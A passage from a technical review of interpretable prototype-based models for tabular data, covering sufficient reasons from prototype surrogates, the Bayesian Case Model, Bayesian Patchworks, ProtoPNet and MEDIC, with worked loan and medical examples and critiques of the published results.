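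Requiring the class to hold for every possible row can make reasons very long when columns are numeric. Suppose each class has one prototype and the distance is Euclidean. If the two prototypes differ in age and the reason leaves age free, an extreme enough age, such as a million or minus a million, always makes the other prototype nearer. The reason therefore has to include every column in which the prototypes differ, which may be every column in the table. Limiting each column to a realistic range would help, and the check would still be fast under Euclidean distance.

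A sufficient reason of this kind is also limited because it explains the surrogate, the classifier that copies the label of the nearest prototype, and not the black box. For example, suppose a dataset has three yes/no columns for high debt, low income and short time in the job. Model A refuses everyone with high debt and ignores the other two columns. The refused prototype has "yes" in all three columns, the accepted prototype has "no" in all three, and the distance is the number of columns that differ. The surrogate then refuses anyone with at least two "yes" answers.

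Suppose an applicant has high debt and a low income but has been in the same job for a long time, and both classifiers refuse the application. For the surrogate, the only minimal reason is high debt together with low income, because if only one of these is held fixed, the applicant could end up closer to the accepted prototype. For model A, the bank's model, high debt is enough. The surrogate's minimal reason is correct for the surrogate, but it includes income, which the bank's model never uses.

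High fidelity doesn't rule this out. The surrogate and model A disagree on only two of the eight possible rows: high debt with neither other problem, and both other problems without high debt. If the data contain no such applicants, fidelity is 100%, but the surrogate's reason still includes income. Barceló and colleagues don't cover tree-space distance, so their shortcut for checking the guarantee may not work with it.

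## Prototypes made of a few features: the Bayesian Case Model and MEDIC

A sufficient reason computed from prototypes explains the surrogate, so it can include a column that the bank's own model never uses. This mismatch disappears if the prototypes are part of the model that makes the decision. Some researchers have built models of this kind, or close to it, and have also given each prototype a short list of features so that the user doesn't have to guess which columns in the row matter.

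### A real row with its defining features

Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, wanted examples that need to resemble a new case only in the respects that matter. For example, someone who likes the same horror films as you can recommend more of them, even if you like different cartoons. The model sorts the rows of a table into clusters. For each cluster, it picks a real row as the prototype and learns the subset of features that defines it.

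The model assumes a process that could have produced the data, then looks for the prototypes and subsets that make the observed rows likely. In this process, every possible value $v$ of feature $j$ has a score in each cluster:

$$g_j(v)=\lambda\,\bigl(1+c\cdot\mathbf{1}[\omega_j=1\text{ and }p_j=v]\bigr)$$

Here $p_j$ is the prototype's value, $\omega_j$ is 1 if the feature belongs to the defining subset and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. A value's expected share of the cluster is its score divided by the total score of all values of that feature. Suppose debt, income and region have three possible values each, and a cluster's prototype has high debt, medium income and southern region, with only debt in the defining subset. With $\lambda=1$ and $c=50$, high debt scores 51 and the other two debt levels score 1 each, so about 96% of the cluster should have high debt. Every income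 and region scores 1, so the prototype's income and region have no influence on the other members.

The program starts with random clusters, prototypes and subsets, then revises them in turn, each time using the current values of the rest. In a collection of recipes, it found a cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose defining ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato.

These subsets don't quite answer the loan applicant's question, because the model learns them without class labels. It favours features on which the members of a cluster agree. On images of handwritten digits, it first selected pixels near the border, which are blank in almost every image, and later more useful ones, such as the blank area on the left of a 7, where a 9 would have part of its loop. In loan data, region could enter the subset just because most members of a cluster live in the south,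 even if the bank ignores region. To classify rows, Kim and colleagues pass each row's cluster weights to a separate classifier, so the features that define a cluster can't be read as a list of the features behind a prediction.

*Bayesian Patchworks* (Moghaddass and Rudin, 2018) addressed part of this problem with a model that does learn from classes. The model treats a new patient as a patchwork of past patients, called neighbours, and chooses the relevant features separately for each pairing of the new patient with a neighbour. A patient with a heart condition and a hip injury can then have one neighbour with a similar heart and another with a similar hip. The Bayesian Case Model instead uses the same subset of features for everybody in a cluster.

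The neighbours then vote on the diagnosis. If four of a patient's five neighbours had heart disease and the model's two voting constants are both 1, the expected probability of heart disease is $(1+4)/(2+5)$, or 71%. Each neighbour gets one vote, whether it shares one relevant feature with the patient or ten. The selected features therefore explain why a past patient has a vote, but not how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis.

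### An experiment with recipes

Kim and colleagues tested their prototypes on 24 people. Each person read the ingredients of 16 recipes, without names or instructions, and assigned every recipe to one of four to six clusters. The program described each cluster by its prototype's ingredients for half of the recipes, and for the other half by the most typical ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method that describes clusters by how often each feature occurs. Both descriptions of a cluster were equally long, and both models had put these recipes in the same clusters, so only the descriptions differed.

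People were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA's lists, based on 192 answers for each. They took about the same time with both, averaging 32 seconds per question. Their ratings showed no significant preference, even though they did better with prototypes. Opinions also failed to reflect performance in several of the experiments with example cases.

The result is good evidence that a whole example can convey a category better than a list of its common features. It doesn't establish whether the defining subsets help, because Kim and colleagues left them out of the display, so participants never learned that beer, chili powder and tomato defined the chili cluster. Participants also knew about food already, and somebody who recognises a chili recipe can match it with another without working out which ingredients the model used. A test of the subsets would need a third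 group who saw the same prototypes with the defining ingredients marked.

### From image patches to table columns

ProtoPNet is a neural network that classifies images using parts of examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. The network divides a picture into a 7-by-7 grid and turns each cell into a list of numbers. It compares every cell with ten learned prototypes per species and keeps the best match for each prototype. It then scores each species with a weighted sum of these similarities. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototypical head with a similarity of 6.5, and the wing matched a prototypical wing with a similarity of 4.4.

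During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real picture of the same species, so that people can look at it. The highlighted patches are part of the calculation that produces the prediction, whereas most of the methods for tables work out an explanation afterwards. Depending on the underlying network, ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the ordinary version of the same network to 2.9 points above it.

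The same design doesn't transfer directly to tables. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so a square patch of an image is likely to contain something recognisable. Neighbouring columns in a table need not be related. Age may be next to income only because somebody typed the headings in that order, and shuffling the columns would change every patch without changing the data. A network for tables therefore has to learn which columns belong together. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on models with prototypical parts. Of these, 42 dealt with images, and the count has no category for tables.

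### How MEDIC forms and compares parts

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, designed a network called MEDIC to fill this gap. It first divides each numeric column into three bins, roughly low, medium and high, and learns where the bins lie. Each bin $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$. Early in training, a value belongs partly to every bin, with the share

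$$\tilde b_k(x)=\frac{\exp\!\left(-(x-\mu_k)^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\!\left(-(x-\mu_m)^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the share falls with distance from the centre. Take a debt ratio of 0.55, a width of 0.15, and bins centred on 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft bins | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Hard bins | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The soft version is necessary because training a neural network involves making small adjustments based on how they affect its errors. Moving a centre slightly changes all three soft shares, but usually leaves a value in the same hard bin. Once the centres have settled, the program switches to hard bins and assigns each value to the nearest centre. The boundaries lie halfway between the centres, here at 0.35 and 0.65.

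After binning, each applicant's row in a loan table with four numeric columns becomes a list $b(x)$ of twelve entries, each 0 or 1. MEDIC multiplies this list by several masks. For example, a mask that keeps the debt and income entries and sets the others to zero could leave the part "middle debt and low income". The training loss includes a penalty proportional to the average size of the mask entries, which pushes most of them to zero and keeps the parts short.

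A small neural network $e$ then converts each part into an embedding, a list of between 2 and 16 numbers. Each prototype $z_j$ is a list of the same length. For every prototype, MEDIC keeps the distance to the applicant's closest part:

$$D_j(x)=\min_i\,\bigl\lVert e\bigl(m_i\odot b(x)\bigr)-z_j\bigr\rVert$$

Here $m_i$ is the $i$-th mask and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A linear layer computes a weighted sum of the distances for each class and converts these sums into probabilities.

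The network trains in three stages. The first uses soft bins and trains everything together, including the prototypes, with an objective that favors prototypes that are far apart. The second switches to hard bins, fixes their boundaries, rounds each mask entry to 0 or 1, and continues training the rest of the network. The third replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real patient's record, then adjusts only the linear layer to keep the replacement from lowering accuracy.

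### Learned parts and accuracy

The shortest part that MEDIC learned from a data set on cirrhosis, a liver disease, has three conditions:

- bilirubin from 0.79 up to 3.43 (a pigment that builds up when the liver works poorly)
- no enlarged liver
- no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin.

This is much easier to read than a complete patient record, and it names the columns and gives their ranges. Other parts are longer, with up to nine conditions. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend adjusting the sparsity penalty until parts have fewer than about five to seven features. They count 14 different parts on this data set, although the program could have used 52 prototypes. Two of the 14 they print are identical, so there may be only 13.

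Readable parts can also reveal a mistake in the set-up. Five of the 14 parts use the number of days since the patient registered for the study. In this data set, the count stops when the patient dies, has a liver transplant or reaches the end of the study, so nobody could know the final number when making a prediction. Karolczak and Stefanowski don't raise this problem, and at one point they describe the column as the length of hospital stays. Anyone who knows the data can find the problem by reading the parts, but it would be harder to find in a forest of hundreds of trees.

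MEDIC was compared with four other models on three medical data sets of 312, 158 and 768 patients. Each score is the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of sick people a model identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it identifies).

| | Cirrhosis | Kidney disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.733 |
| Random forest | 0.674 | 1.000 | 0.743 |
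| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.745 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.738 |
| MEDIC | 0.689 | 1.000 | 0.737 |

MEDIC did about as well as the black boxes. Its lead on the cirrhosis data is small, and the comparison gives no margins of error. The smallest class in that data set has only 19 patients, so the results for a few of them could change the models' ranking. On the kidney disease data, three of the five models had perfect scores, so the task is too easy to distinguish the models well.

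Karolczak and Stefanowski didn't test MEDIC with unbinned values, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of dividing values into bins. The closest comparison is with the ordinary neural network, which scored 0.012 lower than MEDIC on cirrhosis and 0.001 higher on diabetes. Any loss from binning must have been small on these data, unless other parts of the design made up for it.

Binning can still matter for individual patients, because once the bins are hard, MEDIC can't distinguish two values in the same bin. It treats bilirubin readings of 0.80 and 3.40 alike but separates 0.78 from 0.80. In the loan example, debt ratios of 0.55 and 0.40 would both fall in the middle bin, so an applicant who paid off enough debt to go from 0.55 to 0.40 would get the same answer as before. Training could move a boundary closer to 0.50 if the data contained enough such cases, but three bins allow only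 two boundaries per column, and some relationships need more.

Karolczak and Stefanowski point out that several learned boundaries are close to clinical limits. The boundary for albumin, a protein made by the liver, is 3.7, and the clinical lower limit is 3.5. For triglycerides, the boundary is 137 and the upper limit is 150. The boundaries for clotting time, 10.52 and 10.93 seconds, are less convincing because they fall inside the normal range of 10 to 13, so they separate some patients with normal clotting times from others.

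### What a match can still hide

A part lists a few conditions, and a reader would expect a patient who matches it closely to meet most of them. Karolczak and Stefanowski's own example breaks this expectation. They show a patient whom MEDIC put in the class that died, along with the five parts most similar to the patient's record. The part in second place has a similarity of 0.846:

| Condition in the part | Patient | Met? |
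|---|---|---|
| No enlarged liver | Enlarged liver | no |
| No spider-shaped blood vessels | None | yes |
| Cholesterol at least 667 | 370 | no |
| Copper at least 104 | 42 | no |

The patient meets one of the four conditions. In the other four parts, the patient meets between 44% and 57% of the conditions, assuming that a limit printed as 366 should be 3668, as in the list of learned bins. The three-condition part with bilirubin fits better, since the patient meets two of its conditions, but it is not among the five. All five parts require a liver of normal size, which this patient doesn't have. Karolczak and Stefanowski mistakenly name "no hepatomegaly" (no enlarged liver) among the signals that contributed to the classification, and a doctor reading the list could easily do the same.

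The embedding makes such matches possible. Suppose a part consists of high debt and low income, and MEDIC converts it into the single number

$$e=2\times\text{high debt}+0.2\times\text{low income}$$

where each condition counts as 1 if the applicant meets it and 0 if not. The prototype, which meets both, has an embedding of 2.2. An applicant with high debt and a good income gets 2.0, at a distance of 0.2, while one with a low income and little debt gets 0.2, at a distance of 2.0. Debt is almost entirely responsible for a close match, but the user sees two conditions that look equally important.

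The formula for $D_j$ takes the smallest distance over all of the patient's parts, but it doesn't require the closest part to use the same columns as the prototype. A part about cholesterol and copper could therefore match a prototype about bilirubin if the small network gives them similar embeddings. The published example shows the prototypes but not the parts of the patient's record that matched them.

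It also doesn't show the weights in the linear layer, so a user learns that a part is similar to the patient, but not whether that similarity raised or lowered the predicted risk of death. ProtoPNet is clearer because each prototype belongs to a class, and training starts with a positive weight for that class and negative weights for the others.

Image classifiers have the same problem. Elhadri and colleagues note that users can't tell from a matching patch whether the network responded to its colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a method that explains ProtoPNet's prototypes after training. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property of the input, such as the colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. This stays faithful to the model, unlike asking a language model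 to describe the likeness.

The same test would be easy to run on MEDIC. For a part with four conditions, a program could change the patient's value for each condition in turn and measure how much the match changes. In the loan example, removing high debt would change the embedding by 2 and removing low income would change it by 0.2. The display could then show the more important condition first. Like any test that changes one feature at a time, this one can miss two conditions that substitute for each other, but a short part has few enough pairs of conditions to test them too.

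### Parts defined by ranges of values

In their position paper arguing for prototypes in general, Karolczak and Stefanowski propose that a part in tabular data should be a concept, meaning a combination of features with specific values that the model uses as one unit when it assigns a class. Their example is financial instability, which combines an income between 15,000 and 25,000 dollars with a debt above 5,000. The concept need not make sense to a person. If a model bases its estimate of financial risk on applicant numbers from 1,000 to 5,000 and a time after noon, stating the part in full lets the user see that the model has learned a meaningless shortcut.

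Karolczak and Stefanowski use this definition to criticise earlier work such as TabCBM (Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues, 2023), a network that learns concepts for tables and can do so without examples labelled by people. They call its concepts "value-agnostic" because each is a mask that selects features, such as income and debt, without specifying whether high or low values make up the concept.

Loan model C shows why that could matter. It refused one applicant with little debt who had just started work, and another with heavy debt and a long employment history. A mask would select debt and years in the job for both applicants. Ranges would separate "little debt and a new job" from "heavy debt and a long time in the job", but they still wouldn't show that the second applicant's long employment counted against the refusal. A part joins its conditions with "and", so readers will tend to take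 them all as reasons for the prediction.

The criticism applies more to the masks TabCBM shows than to the concepts it computes. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (Sarkar et al., 2024) describes these concepts as nonlinear functions of groups of correlated features. Such a function can respond quite differently to high and low values, even though the mask looks the same. A correct mask is enough for a user who asks only which columns the model used, but an applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off needs the ranges of values.

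Pendyala and Choi (2022), in *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data*, adapted a method from image recognition that measures how strongly a concept affects a model's output. The user has to define each concept by collecting examples that have it and examples that don't. Karolczak and Stefanowski object that this assumes perfect knowledge of the subject and can't reveal a concept nobody thought of, such as the one based on applicant numbers.

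They also criticize MEDIC, calling it specific to medicine because it relies on reference norms for laboratory tests. That seems too harsh, since MEDIC learns its boundaries from the data and its binning formula could be applied to a debt ratio as easily as to a blood test. A more accurate criticism is that nobody has shown whether MEDIC works outside medicine.

They conclude more broadly that no existing network discovers such parts by itself across different kinds of table. They want new networks that can translate an internal prototype back into exact ranges, and that measure distance so that two rows are close only if the model treats them alike. Tables with thousands of columns would also need parts that combine into larger concepts. *XNNTab*, a network for tables in general that Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert introduced in December 2025, breaks its internal features into simpler ones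 and gives each a readable concept. It beat other interpretable models and came close to ordinary neural networks, but it doesn't compare cases with prototypes.

Researchers also lack a shared benchmark. To check whether a network has found the right parts, they need data with known answers. At present, people have to judge the parts by eye. Karolczak and Stefanowski propose building artificial tables with known ranges hidden in them, so that a program can measure how exactly a network recovers each range. Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether TabCBM could find known concepts in artificial data, and Pendyala and Choi also used a data set with known answers, but these tests don't provide a shared standard for concepts defined by value ranges.

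Karolczak and Stefanowski also think parts could be useful for advising applicants. A counterfactual often leaves the applicant just past the decision boundary, where a small drop in income could undo the approval. A part typical of accepted applicants could be a safer target. With MEDIC, however, meeting every condition of a part wouldn't guarantee approval, because the other parts also affect the predicted class.

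### The cost of replacing the model

The main drawback of these models is that they can't explain a black box that a bank or hospital already uses. If a random forest refused applicant $x$, a MEDIC network trained on the same past loans would have its own bins, parts and weights, and might even accept $x$. If the bank trained MEDIC to reproduce the forest's decisions instead of the real outcomes, MEDIC would be another surrogate, which could agree with the forest while using different columns. Alike parts and the other methods that start from the existing model avoid this problem, though their importance scores have other weaknesses.

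An organisation willing to replace its model could also use something simpler, such as a decision tree. A tree has exact thresholds and applies them without an embedding, so it is clear which conditions a case met. Karolczak and Stefanowski leave trees and rules out of their preferred combination of methods because these divide the data into coarse boxes, but a part such as an income between 15,000 and 25,000 dollars with a debt above 5,000 is also a box. Unlike a rule, which either applies or doesn't, a part can match to a degree. This flexibility may help accuracy, but it also allowed a patient who met one of four conditions to count as a close match.

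In the three medical comparisons, MEDIC scored 0.033 higher than the decision tree on cirrhosis, 0.011 higher on kidney disease and 0.004 higher on diabetes. The search for the best tree allowed up to 30 levels, so some of these trees may have been too large to read. A comparison with a tree limited to four or five levels would better show how much accuracy a hospital would gain by choosing MEDIC over a model a doctor can follow in full.
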